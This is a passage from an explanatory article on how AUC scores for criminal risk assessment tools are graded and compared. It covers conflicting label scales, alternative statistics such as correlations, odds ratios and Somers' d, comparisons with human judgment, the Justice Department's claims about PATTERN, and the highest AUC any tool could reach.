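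The figure of .70 has no special place on the effect-size scale, where it falls near the top of "good". On diagnostic scales it is the point where "poor" ends, so meeting it is a modest achievement. The standard also doesn't help much against the criticism. If the two-question scale really was about as accurate, it would meet the standard too. (The company disputed that comparison, arguing that the researchers had probably developed and tested their scale on the same data, which tends to make a scale look better than it is.)

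The AUC is used in court as well as in marketing. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues point out that arguments about the accuracy of COMPAS in *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court case, relied on it. They also list equivant's 2019 guide among the documents acknowledging that AUC labels should depend on context.

### Four AUCs on six scales

The table applies the scales to four AUCs within or close to the usual range for criminal justice tools.

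| Scale | .60 | .68 | .72 | .78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections (Desmarais and Singh, 2013) | Fair | Good | Excellent | Excellent |
| Swets, 1988 | Rather low | Rather low | Useful for some purposes | Useful for some purposes |
| Hosmer, Lemeshow and Sturdivant, 2013 | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| School marks | Fail or poor | Poor | Fair | Fair |
| Third scale in White and colleagues | Acceptable | Acceptable | Fair | Fair |
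| *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* | No label | Modest to moderate | Moderate to strong | No label |

An AUC of .60 has two grades on the school-mark scale because MRC CBU's bands share their endpoints.

The most confusing word is "fair". It covers AUCs from .55 to .63 on the corrections scale and from .70 to .80 on the school-mark scale. The ranges don't overlap, so a tool rated "fair" on the school-mark scale always ranks people better than one rated "fair" on the corrections scale. If a county is told only that its tool is "fair", the tool's AUC could be .58 or .78.

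"Excellent" starts at .71 in the corrections bands, .80 in the textbook and .90 in the school marks. An AUC of .85 is therefore "excellent" on the first two scales and "good" on the third. The scales disagree most between about .65 and .80, a range that includes many of the better results for criminal justice tools, and they disagree less at higher AUCs.

Fixed boundaries also offer less protection when there are several published scales, because a developer can choose which one to cite after seeing the result. An AUC of .72 could be called "excellent", "moderate to strong" or "acceptable", depending on the scale, and only "acceptable" sounds lukewarm. The simplest protection is to name the scale before the analysis starts and to print the AUC beside the label.

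### Different questions behind the same words

The scales conflict because they grade AUCs against different benchmarks. Critics of risk assessment might say that corrections agencies have lowered their standards, and the agencies might say that medical standards are unrealistic for human behavior, but neither explanation is quite right.

The effect-size scale compares the gap between reoffenders' and non-reoffenders' scores with the gaps that behavioral scientists usually find. By Cohen's table, an AUC of .72 reflects a large difference. The school-mark scale grades a test by how close it comes to sorting everyone perfectly. An AUC of .72 is less than halfway from chance to perfection, so "fair" is also reasonable. Swets asked whether a test was accurate enough to be useful for something. Northpointe states no comparison for its bands, though its guide later compares COMPAS with rival tools.

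These answers are compatible, just as a man can be tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player. The word "excellent" causes difficulty because it leaves out the comparison. If the Indiana report had described its tool as showing a large difference by the conventions of psychology, a doctor would have no reason to object.

The diagnostic boundaries don't depend on how serious an error would be. Under UNMC's rough guide, a test for strep throat and a test for cancer with the same AUC would get the same grade. So although jailing someone is at least as serious as most medical decisions, that alone is not a reason for courts to adopt the stricter scale. Diagnostic tests also usually look for a condition that the patient already has, while a risk assessment tool forecasts something that may or may not happen, which is one reason to expect lower AUCs from risk assessment tools. A court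 that wants a higher bar for detention would do better to base it on the number of people it would wrongly detain than on the diagnostic scale's .80 cut-off.

Switching scales would also change the tools' labels much more than how they are grouped. The 2022 review of sentencing tools by Fazel and colleagues found AUCs from .57 to .75 in large independent studies. The school-mark scale divides that range at .60 and .70 into "fail", "poor" and "fair", while the corrections scale divides it at .64 and .71 into "fair", "good" and "excellent". Tools near .66 fall in the middle group on both. A policymaker comparing tools would often reach similar conclusions from either scale, but one deciding whether to use any tool at all would probably react very differently to "poor" and "good".

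The same AUC can be both "large for psychology" and "far from perfect". The scales conflict when one is used to recommend relying on a tool and the other to recommend against it, and neither kind of scale shows which recommendation is right.

### Inconsistent use in research and government

Singh, Desmarais and Van Dorn (2013), in *Measurement of Predictive Validity in Violence Risk Assessment Studies*, reviewed 47 studies, published between 1990 and 2011, of 25 violence risk instruments. All 47 reported an AUC, but they defined AUC analysis inconsistently, often misinterpreted the findings, and used different benchmarks for a small, moderate or large AUC.

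Specialists studying the same kind of tool, and using effect-size terms, also set the boundaries in different places, so the disagreement was not only between medicine and criminal justice. Readers could not assume that a "large" result in one study meant better performance than a "moderate" result in another.

Singh and colleagues also found that nearly all of the instruments sort people into categories such as low, medium and high risk, but only a minority of the studies calculated how well those categories performed. Merging many scores into a few categories creates ties, which usually pull the AUC toward .5. A study could therefore report the AUC of a detailed point total and give it a flattering grade, while the judge sees only the category. About 60% of the studies also reported other measures, such as correlations, but seldom defined or interpreted them.

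To explain the inconsistency, the reviewers compared reporting practices by type of instrument, authors, region, kind of journal, sample size and year of publication. They found no significant differences. With only 47 studies, they could easily have missed modest ones, but they found no evidence that the problem was confined to one group of researchers or was fading by 2011. They called for standard ways of reporting predictive validity.

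Desmarais and Singh's four grades for corrections tools appeared in the same year and can be read as one attempt at such a standard. They have largely become the standard within American corrections, but elsewhere they added another meaning of "excellent" to those already in print.

Medical researchers also make mistakes with the AUC. White and colleagues found abstracts that treated it as a direct measure of sensitivity or as a regression coefficient. One abstract reported a "highest" AUC of .5, which is no better than chance. White and colleagues came across these examples while reading for another purpose, so the examples don't show how common such errors are, but they do suggest that borrowing grades from medicine would not by itself improve understanding.

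Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues collected descriptions of a "good" AUC from methodology reports on tools that public agencies use. They found that the reports present their labels as absolute, but the labels conflict from one report to another, even within criminal justice. Some of the reports cite Desmarais and Singh's ranges.

One of their examples is a 2020 report that the research organization Mathematica prepared for an arm of the US Department of Education. The report used data from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to predict which students would fail courses, miss school or be suspended. It described an AUC of .70 or higher as "a strong model fit" and cited Rice and Harris's 2005 conversion table. But the table does not contain the word "strong" or a reason to draw a line at .70. An AUC of .70 converts to a d of .74, slightly below what Cohen called large.

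Private companies can be even more generous. In a 2021 report quoted by Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, said that AUCs above .60 suggest a model can tell two classes apart "fairly well". On the school-mark scale, .60 is the boundary between "fail" and "poor".

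## How the AUC grades compare with correlations, odds ratios and Somers' d

Many validation studies report a correlation, an odds ratio or Somers' d instead of an AUC, so Desmarais and Singh's 2013 review applies the same four grades to five statistics. The grades are inconsistent across statistics, and one tool in the review is "poor" by its odds ratio but "excellent" by its AUC. There is good reason to think that much of this gap comes from the statistics rather than the tools.

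### Three alternatives to the AUC

The point-biserial correlation (r) is the ordinary correlation coefficient between a variable with many values, such as a risk score, and one with only two, such as whether a person reoffended. It is 0 when the two are unrelated, and its square is the share of variance they have in common. In the three-group example from the first section, where 20, 40 and 60 people reoffend in groups of 100, r is .33.

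An odds ratio divides the odds of reoffending in one group by the odds in another. In the high group 60 people reoffend and 40 do not, so the odds are 1.5. In the low group 20 reoffend and 80 do not, so the odds are .25. The odds ratio is therefore 6, and a value of 1 would mean no difference. Logistic regression estimates one odds ratio that applies to every extra point on a scale, and it can also adjust for factors such as age and sex.

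Somers' d, which is unrelated to Cohen's d, is calculated from pairs of people, as the AUC is. In its most convenient version, each pair has one reoffender and one non-reoffender, and Somers' d is the number of pairs the tool ranks correctly minus the number it ranks wrongly, divided by the total number of pairs. In the example, the tool ranks 11,600 of the 21,600 pairs correctly and 3,600 wrongly, so Somers' d is .37.

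Desmarais and Singh set the grade boundaries for each statistic as follows.

| Statistic | Poor | Fair | Good | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's d | under .20 | .20–.49 | .50–.79 | over .80 |
| Correlation (r) | under .10 | .10–.23 | .24–.36 | .37–1.00 |
| AUC | under .55 | .55–.63 | .64–.71 | .71–1.00 |
| Odds ratio | under 1.50 | 1.50–2.99 | 3.00–4.99 | over 5.00 |
| Somers' d | under .10 | .10–.19 | .20–.29 | .30–1.00 |

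The rows are not equivalent, because the example tool does not get the same grade from every row. Its AUC of .685 and its correlation of .33 are both "good", but its Somers' d of .37 is "excellent". Its odds ratio for reoffending depends on which groups the researcher compares. It is about 2.4 ("fair") for each move up one group, 3.5 ("good") for the high group against everyone else, and 6 ("excellent") for the high group against the low group.

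### One review, conflicting grades

The grades for real tools also varied with the statistic used. Across the 53 studies, Desmarais and Singh found that performance was generally poor by odds ratio, "good" to "excellent" by Somers' d, and "fair" to "excellent" by both AUC and correlation. But only five tools had an odds ratio, four of which were "poor", and only four had a Somers' d.

Seven tools had more than one statistic. The table shows the grade of each tool's median result, with the number of samples in brackets.

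| Tool | AUC | Correlation | Odds ratio | Somers' d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Good (3) | Fair (1) | Poor (1) | – |
| Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R) | Good (5) | Good (21) | Poor (6) | Good (2) |
| LSI-R, screening version | Fair (1) | Good (1) | – | – |
| Salient Factor Score, 1976 | – | Excellent (1) | – | Good (2) |
| Salient Factor Score, 1981 | – | Excellent (4) | Good (2) | Excellent (5) |
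| Service Planning Instrument for women | Excellent (1) | – | Poor (1) | – |
| Wisconsin Risk and Needs | Good (3) | Fair (6) | Poor (1) | – |

None of the seven tools has the same grade in every column. Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences in performance, because the columns draw on different samples and a tool can work better in one place than another. But the LSI-R is unlikely to have performed badly in just those samples where researchers calculated odds ratios.

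Mixing statistics also affects comparisons that don't mention a statistic. Desmarais and Singh grade the women's Service Planning Instrument "poor" when researchers use its total score and "excellent" when they use its risk categories. This is surprising because merging scores into categories usually loses information. Each grade rests on one study, and the counts imply that the "poor" grade came from an odds ratio and the "excellent" one from an AUC. A prison manager could easily conclude from these grades that the categories work better than the score, when all we know is that the two studies used different statistics.

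Rankings of tools have the same problem. NC State (2016), announcing the journal version of the review, reported that one tool was the most effective at predicting parole or probation violations and that three others were more accurate for new crimes. In the 2013 version, four tools were graded "excellent" at predicting new offenses, two based only on correlations and two based only on AUCs.

### Correlations shrink when reoffending is rare

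The link between Cohen's d and the correlation includes the base rate, p:

r = d / √(d² + 1/(p(1 − p)))

The term p(1 − p) is the variance of the outcome. It is largest when half the group reoffends and approaches zero as reoffending becomes very rare or almost universal. A correlation describes how much two things vary together, so it falls when one of them hardly varies. A tool with a d of .8 has an AUC of .71 whatever the base rate, but its correlation with reoffending is lower when reoffending is very rare or almost universal.

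| Share who reoffend | r | Grade for r |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | .37 | Excellent |
| 25% | .33 | Good |
| 10% | .23 | Fair |
| 5% | .17 | Fair |
| 1% | .08 | Poor |

The tool separates reoffenders from non-reoffenders equally well in every row. It reaches "excellent" only if the base rate is between about 40% and 60%, because the correlation bands assume that half the group reoffends. Their boundaries of .10, .24 and .37 are the values that McGrath and Meyer (2006), in *When Effect Sizes Disagree*, give for small, medium and large correlations when the two groups are equal in size. (Desmarais and Singh at least avoided a common mistake. Cohen's better-known benchmarks for correlations, which put "large" at .50, were meant for a different kind of correlation and would have been harsher still.)

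Rare outcomes can sharply lower the highest correlation a tool can reach. Singh notes that if only 1% of a group is violent, the maximum is .27, so no tool could come close to "excellent". A tool with a correlation of .20 would be near that maximum but still only "fair".

McGrath and Meyer give an example in which combining two groups produced a higher average correlation than either group did alone. In one study, people faked mental illness on a personality test, either to seem insane to a court or to get into a psychiatric hospital. Researchers compared each set of fakers with the same 432 patients. Across eight indicators of faking, the average correlation was .39 for the first set, .49 for the second and .54 for both together, because combining the sets raised the share of fakers from 5% or 6% to nearly 11%. The average d for the combined sets was 2.20, which fell between the 1.98 and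 2.39 for the separate sets.

McGrath and Meyer still think a statistic that responds to the base rate is a better guide than d to how useful a predictor will be in practice. The correlation between smoking and lung cancer is only about .10, even though smokers have about 11 times the risk, because most smokers never develop the disease. Predictions of cancer from smoking alone would be wrong very often, and the low correlation reflects that. McGrath and Meyer list recidivism among the outcomes for which reviewers should calculate each effect with a realistic base rate.

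So d is suitable for grading the tool itself, and r for grading its use on a particular population. Comparing r with one fixed set of boundaries doesn't work when r is calculated at each study's own base rate, because a grade of "fair" could mean either a weak tool or a rare outcome. A correlation of .23 corresponds to an AUC of .63 at a base rate of 50% and .71 at a base rate of 10%.

McGrath and Meyer propose adjusting the boundaries to how common the outcome is. If 5% of a group has the outcome, a "large" correlation starts at .17 instead of .37. They apply this to a hopelessness questionnaire that researchers used to predict suicide among psychiatric patients, 1.3% of whom died by suicide. Its correlation of .077 is below the usual boundary for a small effect but above the adjusted boundary for a medium one, .057. They recommend reading it both ways, as a weak predictor in absolute terms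 and a fairly good one for something so rare. However, the adjusted boundaries are derived from Cohen's d, so an adjusted grade for r is the same as the grade for d.

### Odds ratios depend on the size of a point

Suppose a study of a long questionnaire finds that each extra point multiplies the odds of reoffending by 1.08. By the 2013 bands that is "poor", since it is far below 1.50. But a point is a small step if scores are widely spread. If the standard deviation within each group is 8 points, the tool is quite respectable:

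1. The natural logarithm of 1.08 is .077, which is how much the log odds rise with each point.
2. When scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, that rise equals the gap between the two averages divided by the variance. Multiplying it by the standard deviation gives the gap in standard deviations, which is d. Here d is .077 × 8, or about .62.
3. By the formula in the section on Cohen's effect sizes, a d of .62 corresponds to an AUC of about .67, which is "good".

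The researcher could get any grade from these data by changing the unit of the odds ratio, which is 1.08 per point ("poor"), 2.2 per ten points ("fair"), 4.7 per 20 points ("good") and 6.8 per 25 points ("excellent"). A tool with this spread would need an AUC of about .99 to have a per-point odds ratio of even 1.50.

Desmarais and Singh don't print the odds ratios or say what units the studies used. But their glossary explains an odds ratio in terms of a risk estimate being "one higher", which suggests that at least some were per point. The grades fit this too. The four tools with "poor" odds ratios have 53, 54, 70 and 100 items, while the only "good" one, the 1981 Salient Factor Score, has six. This evidence is only suggestive, because the number of items isn't the same as the spread of scores, and the Salient Factor Score also did well on other statistics.

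The 2022 study *Long Term Recidivism Rates Among Individuals at High Risk to Sexually Reoffend* warns that per-point figures are hard to interpret because they vary with the scaling of the tool. It reports an average odds ratio of 1.28 per point over five years for the Static-99R, the revised Static-99, in samples preselected as high risk. That is "poor" on Desmarais and Singh's bands. If the standard deviation were 2.5 points, an odds ratio of 1.28 would imply the same d and AUC as the questionnaire's 1.08.

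The odds-ratio boundaries were not made for risk scores. Desmarais and Singh based them on an epidemiology article, *How big is a big odds ratio?* (Chen, Cohen and Chen, 2010), which compares people exposed and unexposed to a risk. It finds that odds ratios of 1.68, 3.47 and 6.71 match Jacob Cohen's small, medium and large effects when 1% of the unexposed group has the disease. It adds that d is below .2 when the odds ratio is under 1.5 and above .8 when it is over 5. The 2013 table uses 1.5 and 5 as its outer boundaries.

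Few groups of released prisoners have a reoffending rate of 1%. If 40% of the unexposed group reoffend, the same calculation equates a d of .8 with an odds ratio of about 3.6, which would be only "good" in the 2013 table. The bands are therefore too strict for common outcomes, even when the odds ratio compares two groups and units are not an issue.

Other sources use different cut-offs. The R Documentation page for *interpret_oddsratio*, a function that labels odds ratios, gives Chen and colleagues' values and a second set, 1.44, 2.48 and 4.27, also derived from Cohen's d. An odds ratio of 4.5 would be "medium" on Chen and colleagues' values and "large" on the second set. East Carolina University lists 1.52, 2.74 and 4.72, along with Ferguson's recommendation of 2 as the minimum for practical significance, 3 as moderate and 4 as strong.

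### Two versions of Somers' d

Somers' d ought to be the easiest of the three to compare with the AUC. In the version described above, it is simply the AUC stretched to run from 0 to 1:

Somers' d = 2 × AUC − 1

A Somers' d of .30 is equivalent to an AUC of .65, but Desmarais and Singh's table grades the Somers' d "excellent" and the AUC "good". It also grades an AUC of .60 "fair" but the equivalent Somers' d of .20 "good". To match Cohen's d values of .2, .5 and .8, the boundaries for Somers' d should be about .11, .28 and .43. The table's lowest boundary is close, but the one for "good" is .08 too low and the one for "excellent" is .13 too low.

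That would explain why Somers' d produced such favorable grades, if the studies used this version. Somers' d treats one variable as the predictor and the other as the outcome, and a second version swaps them. The first version divides by the number of pairs whose outcomes differ, and the second by the number whose scores differ. The three-group example has 30,000 pairs with different scores, so the second version gives (11,600 − 3,600) / 30,000 = .27, which lowers the tool's grade from "excellent" to "good" on the same data.

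Unlike the first version, the second depends on the base rate. If no two people share a score, it equals another statistic called Kendall's tau. A formula in *Connecting population-level AUC and latent scale-invariant R² via Semiparametric Gaussian Copula* (2019) links tau to the AUC, and rearranging it gives

Kendall's tau = 4p(1 − p) × (AUC − .5)

At a base rate of 50%, a value of .30 would require an AUC of .80, so the 2013 bands would be strict rather than generous. At 10%, a tool that ranked everyone perfectly would score only .18, which is "fair" under those bands.

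Desmarais and Singh's glossary describes Somers' d as the direction and strength of an association but doesn't specify which version they mean, and the printed results don't make it clear. All four tools with a Somers' d were the LSI-R or editions of the Salient Factor Score, so the habits of a few research teams could determine which version the whole column uses. The 1981 edition's "excellent" has some support from its correlations, which earned the same grade in four samples. Somers' d is the only evidence for the 1974 edition's "good", which could correspond to quite different AUCs depending on the version.

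### What the AUC gains and loses by ignoring the base rate

The AUC has advantages over these alternatives because it doesn't change with the base rate or the size of a point on the tool's scale, and it has only one version. AUCs from a county with a 10% reoffending rate and one with a 50% rate are comparable, but their correlations are not. Cohen's d is also unaffected by the base rate and the size of a point, so reviewers often convert results into d or the AUC. *Risk Tools Predict Recidivism for Men With Low Intellectual Ability*, a 2026 meta-analysis, calculated d from average scores and standard deviations in 13 studies and from AUCs alone in two more.

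Converting the statistics before grading them would have removed much of the trouble in the 2013 review. The conversion requires the base rate for a correlation, the standard deviation for a per-point odds ratio, and, for Somers' d, knowing which version was reported. With a base rate (p) of 10%, dividing a correlation (r) of .23 by √((1 − r²) × p(1 − p)) gives a Cohen's d of .8.

The drawback is that an AUC doesn't reflect how rare the outcome is. Karvelis, Felsky and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating biomarkers and prediction models with E2P Simulator*, introduce a free web tool that converts between d, r, the AUC and measures of practical usefulness once the user enters a base rate. They made it for psychiatry but suggest that law and forensic psychology could use it too. In one example, 8% of a population is depressed, and a test for depression has a d of .8 and an AUC of .71. At a plausible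 cut-off, only 22% of the people it flags are depressed.

Another of their examples is closer to a criminal risk assessment because it forecasts an event. A model that used hospital records to predict suicide attempts and self-harm also had an AUC of .71, with a base rate they put at 3.9%. At the cut-off they consider reasonable, 6% of the flagged patients would make an attempt. The AUC would be "excellent" on the corrections scale. The corresponding correlation is about .15, or "fair", which would have given at least some indication of how hard attempts are to predict.

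But a hospital or a court couldn't work out from a correlation of .15 how many of the flagged people would be false alarms, and the correlation would make the model look worse than one that discriminates equally well but predicts a more common event. Karvelis and colleagues accept that the AUC is valuable for comparing how well models discriminate in different settings because it doesn't depend on the base rate, even though it can obscure their practical value. A study that reports both the AUC and the local base rate lets readers make that comparison and work out the correlation.

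## What an AUC can be compared with: existing tools, human judgment and the best possible score

Whether an AUC of .70 is high or low depends on what it is compared with. Most criminal justice tools score between about .60 and .75 in large independent studies, so .70 is a respectable result for the field. It is also better than most people achieve when they predict reoffending without a tool. No tool could reach 1, because whether a person reoffends depends partly on what happens after the hearing. These comparisons can help a court choose a tool, but they don't show that even the best one is accurate enough to justify detention.

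### How existing tools score

In *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, Fazel and colleagues looked for studies that had compared scores on 11 commonly used tools with later offending. They found 36, covering 597,665 people in seven countries. Their main analysis kept only the 16 studies that had more than 500 people and no author who had helped develop the tool. The AUCs in these studies ranged from .57 to .75. Four tools had more than one such study, so the researchers could pool their results.

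| Tool | Large independent studies | Pooled AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA) | 2 | .73 | .73–.74 |
| Static-99 | 4 | .66 | .60–.73 |
| Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R) | 6 | .64 | .60–.68 |
| Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) | 2 | .62 | .53–.70 |

The PCRA, which federal probation officers use, seems to have a clear lead, but Fazel and colleagues thought two studies were too few to call it better than the rest. They also cite other research in which its AUC for sexual offences was only .63. The PCL-R comes last, which is less surprising because it is meant to measure psychopathy.

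The evidence also has weaknesses, although it covers 597,665 people. Two of the 11 tools, including Indiana's, had no eligible study, and two others had been tested only by their developers. Small studies and developers' own studies typically reported higher AUCs. Fazel and colleagues rated 14 of the 16 main studies at high risk of bias. One common reason was that American researchers could usually see only one state's records, so a person arrested after moving to another state would count as a non-reoffender. Only two of the 36 studies reported calibration, both for the Static-99. In one of them, the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were.

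Fazel and colleagues declined to use AUC thresholds because the published ones are inconsistent and the right one depends on how a court uses the tool. Yet they describe the tools' performance as "poor to moderate" without stating the cut-offs for those grades. They also give OxRec, with an AUC of .76, as an example of a better tool. Fazel is the first author of the paper they cite for that figure, so that paper would probably have failed their own test of independence.

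Reviews in neighboring fields have found similar AUCs. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies of 36 tools, covering 10,460 people who had left secure psychiatric hospitals. Pooled AUCs for violent reoffending were .64 for the Static-99 and .69 for both the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) and the HCR-20, a 20-item guide to violence risk. The highest was .72, for the ten HCR-20 items that deal with a patient's history. Across all the studies, including the small ones, AUCs for violence ranged from .39 to .86. Only one study reported calibration.

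Across 15 studies with 3,932 people, the VRAG-R, the 2013 revision of the VRAG, has a pooled AUC of .71 for any reoffending and .72 for violence, but only .65 for sexual offences. Ryland and colleagues (2025) pooled 29 studies of tools that police officers use and found an AUC of .67, according to Burghart's summary of *Risk assessment at the policing stage*. Tools for violence between partners had the lowest AUC, at .64, and studies led by a tool's developers again reported better results than independent ones.

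One defense of the corrections scale is that "excellent" means excellent for this kind of work. These figures give some support to that defense, which Cohen's benchmarks could not provide. Of the pooled AUCs above, only those for the PCRA, the HCR-20's history items and the VRAG-R reach .71, so the boundary roughly marks the top of the field. But this is a coincidence, and if tools improved, the boundary would need to move to keep marking the top.

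### PATTERN and the 15% claim

The US Justice Department has made a bolder comparison for PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), which federal prisons use under the First Step Act of 2018. *The First Step Act of 2018* (2019) introduced the tool and described its accuracy as surpassing "what is commonly found" among American correctional tools. The department put the advantage at 15%.

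PATTERN's developers used the records of 222,970 people who left federal prisons between 2009 and 2015. They built the scoring on releases up to 2013 and tested it on releases from 2014 and 2015. Men and women each have their own scale for any reoffending and another for violence. On the men's general scale, someone aged 18 to 25 gets 30 points for age and someone over 60 gets none, while completing more than ten prison programs takes off 12. The outcome was a new arrest or a return to federal custody within three years, which happened to 47% of the group. Staff see the result as one of four risk levels.

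A chart in the report compares BRAVO-R, the instrument on which the developers built PATTERN, with six widely used tools. BRAVO-R's AUCs are .79 for men and .77 for women. The published AUCs for the other six range from .64 to .74 and average .695. An AUC of .80 would be 15% higher than that average in relative terms.

But dividing AUCs is a poor way to compare them, because the scale starts at .5. Measured from .5, .80 is 54% higher than .695. Converted to Cohen's d, it is 65% larger. A tool with an AUC of .80 also ranks about a third fewer pairs wrongly than one with an AUC of .695. The 15% from simple division is the smallest of these four figures.

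A more serious problem is that each of the six AUCs came from a different group of people, and an AUC depends partly on who is in the group. The department explains in the same report that a risk factor predicts better where people vary more on it, and that federal prisoners differ a good deal from state prisoners. Drug offences account for 47% of federal inmates and 15% of state inmates. The department uses this to argue against importing a state tool into federal prisons, yet it chose the six tools partly because each had a published AUC, "which facilitates direct comparison".

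The department made one fair comparison, testing PATTERN and BRAVO-R, the prison service's earlier instrument, on the same releases, and PATTERN performed better. To show that PATTERN is also better than COMPAS or the LSI-R, researchers would have to score the same prisoners with PATTERN and the other tool. In *Reprogramming Recidivism*, a law review article on PATTERN, Cyphert (2020) calls the AUC a weak proxy for accuracy and asks, "More Accurate Than What?"

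PATTERN still does fairly well on its own population. In a later check on people released in 2019, its AUCs were between .745 and .776. Calculated the department's way, these are 7% to 12% above the average of the six tools. They are also near or above the top of Fazel and colleagues' range.

### Tools against people

Without a tool, a court would rely on somebody's judgment, so the tools need comparing with people as well as with each other. The best-known comparison made the tools look bad. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, recruited 400 people online and showed each one 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida. Each description gave the defendant's age, sex, current charge and earlier offences. The participants, who needed no expertise in criminal justice, predicted whether the defendant would commit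 another crime within two years.

In Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), web survey takers predicted reoffending correctly 62% of the time on average, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Pooling several people's answers about each defendant raised their accuracy to 67%. The two-question scale mentioned earlier, from the same study, did nearly as well as COMPAS, which uses 137 features. Dressel concluded that using such tools in courtrooms at all should be called into question.

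Sharad Goel, a Stanford researcher, read the result differently, arguing in Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) that non-experts can compete with an algorithm when someone tells them what to focus on. The descriptions included little besides the strongest predictors. Participants also learned after every answer whether they had been right, which judges seldom do.

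Lin, Jung, Goel and colleagues (2020) then tested this in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*. They collected 32,250 predictions from 645 people on four sets of cases, and gave feedback to only some participants. On two of the sets, some people saw a short description and others also saw ten facts about matters such as work and drug use. Participants chose a probability on a 30-point scale instead of answering yes or no.

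Lin and colleagues got nearly the same result as Dressel and Farid on the same cases. People were right 64% of the time with feedback and 62% without it, compared with 65% for COMPAS. People did worse than the tools on the other three sets of cases. The gap was widest for violent crime, where only 11% of defendants were rearrested. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, people with feedback 83% and people without feedback 60%. The participants kept overestimating the risk even though the researchers repeatedly told them the base rate.

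The 89% accuracy is no better than predicting that nobody would reoffend, so Lin and colleagues also looked at how well each method ranked people by risk. They calculated the share of reoffenders who were in the half of the group that the method rated riskier. Random ranking would give 50%. The table covers the two sets with fuller information, for participants who got no feedback. Its last column converts each share to an approximate AUC, using the bell-curve model from the section on Cohen's effect sizes.

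| Cases | Ranked by | Reoffenders in the riskier half | Approximate AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,954 people, 9% returned to prison | Participants | 58% | .56 |
| | LSI-R | 74% | .69 |
| | Lin and colleagues' own model | 80% | .74 |
| 311 people, 29% rearrested | Participants | 57% | .57 |
| | LSI-R | 62% | .62 |
| | Lin and colleagues' own model | 66% | .66 |

People ranked defendants about as well as the tools when they had only the short descriptions. The extra facts helped the statistical model but hardly helped the people. Dressel and Farid's finding therefore seems to hold when only a few strong predictors are available, and real case files contain much more information.

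The AUC for human predictions also depends on how researchers calculate it. In their 2018 study, Dressel and Farid had only yes-or-no answers, so they ranked defendants by the share of participants who predicted a new crime. That gives the AUC of a crowd, which is often higher than that of its average member. Lin and colleagues calculated an AUC for each person and averaged them, which is closer to measuring a single judge deciding alone, although neither experiment used judges. Dressel and Farid contested Lin and colleagues' results, Scientific American reported.

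For a long time, the evidence comparing tools with unstructured judgment was weaker than its reputation. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021) examined the existing systematic reviews and found none that compared the two directly. Two thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89% had serious methodological problems. Many did not measure anyone's judgment of risk and used legal or administrative decisions instead.

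*Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 studies that compared the two directly, covering 45,673 risk judgments. Total scores on the tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unstructured judgment did. The result held after allowing for risk of bias, and in different populations and settings. This is the best evidence that tools improve on unaided judgment, but it applies to total scores. A judge who sees only "moderate risk", or who overrides the tool, may not get the full benefit.

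*Evidence-based sentencing and scientific evidence* raises a different objection, that "better than clinicians" makes the tools sound too good. Clinical predictions of dangerousness lost credibility in the 1970s and 1980s because they produced more false positives than people would then accept. Better ranking doesn't necessarily solve that problem, because when reoffending is rare, most people flagged by a tool with an AUC of .70 still don't reoffend. And if people's AUC is around .56, as in Lin and colleagues' data, a tool can do much better than they do without being very accurate.

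### Why no tool could reach 1

A diagnostic test looks for a condition the patient already has, so a good enough test could in principle sort everyone correctly. A risk assessment tool predicts reoffending, which may depend on a job offer, a quarrel or a police patrol months later. At the hearing, the most anyone could know is the person's true risk, meaning their chance of reoffending given everything that could be found out that day.

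Suppose the risk estimates from the first section's three-group tool are correct, so that everyone's true risk is 20%, 40% or 60%. The tool's AUC is .685, and no tool could do better. The 3,600 pairs that it ranks wrongly include 800 in which someone from the low group reoffended and someone from the high group did not. Ranking the high-group person first was still correct on the evidence, because that person was three times as likely to reoffend.

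The limit can be worked out for any group. Take two people with true risks *a* and *b*, where *a* is the larger. The chance that only the riskier one reoffends is a(1 − b), and the chance that only the other one does is b(1 − a). The first minus the second is a − b, so the lead of right pairs over wrong pairs equals the gap between the two risks. Averaging that gap over all pairs, and dividing by the chance that exactly one of two people reoffends, gives Somers' d. Converting Somers' d to an AUC gives

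highest possible AUC = .5 + G / (4p(1 − p))

where p is the base rate and G is the average gap between the true risks of two people picked at random. In the three-group example, two people are in the same group a third of the time, one group apart four ninths of the time and two groups apart two ninths of the time. That makes G .178. With a base rate of .4, the highest possible AUC is .5 + .178/.96, or .685, as before.

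If true risks were spread evenly from 0 to 1, G would be one third and the base rate one half, so the highest possible AUC would be 5/6, or .83. This assumption is generous, since it includes people who are almost certain to reoffend and as many who almost certainly won't. Even so, a tool that estimated everyone's risk exactly would fall short of .90, where "excellent" begins on the school-mark scale. In the three-group example, such a tool would not reach even .71, where "excellent" begins on the corrections scale.

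The next table works backwards and shows how far apart two people's true risks must be, on average, before a given AUC is possible.

| Highest possible AUC | Average gap if 40% reoffend | Average gap if 10% reoffend |
|---|---|---|
| .70 | 19 percentage points | 7 percentage points |
| .80 | 29 percentage points | 11 percentage points |
| .90 | 38 percentage points | 14 percentage points |
| 1.00 | 48 percentage points | 18 percentage points |

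An AUC of 1 is possible only if everyone's true risk is either 0 or 100%, as in diagnosis. Otherwise, the highest possible AUC depends on how unequal the risks are, and it isn't necessarily low when the outcome is rare. If 90% of a group have a 2% risk of reoffending and the other 10% have an 80% risk, only about a tenth reoffend, but the highest possible AUC is about .90.

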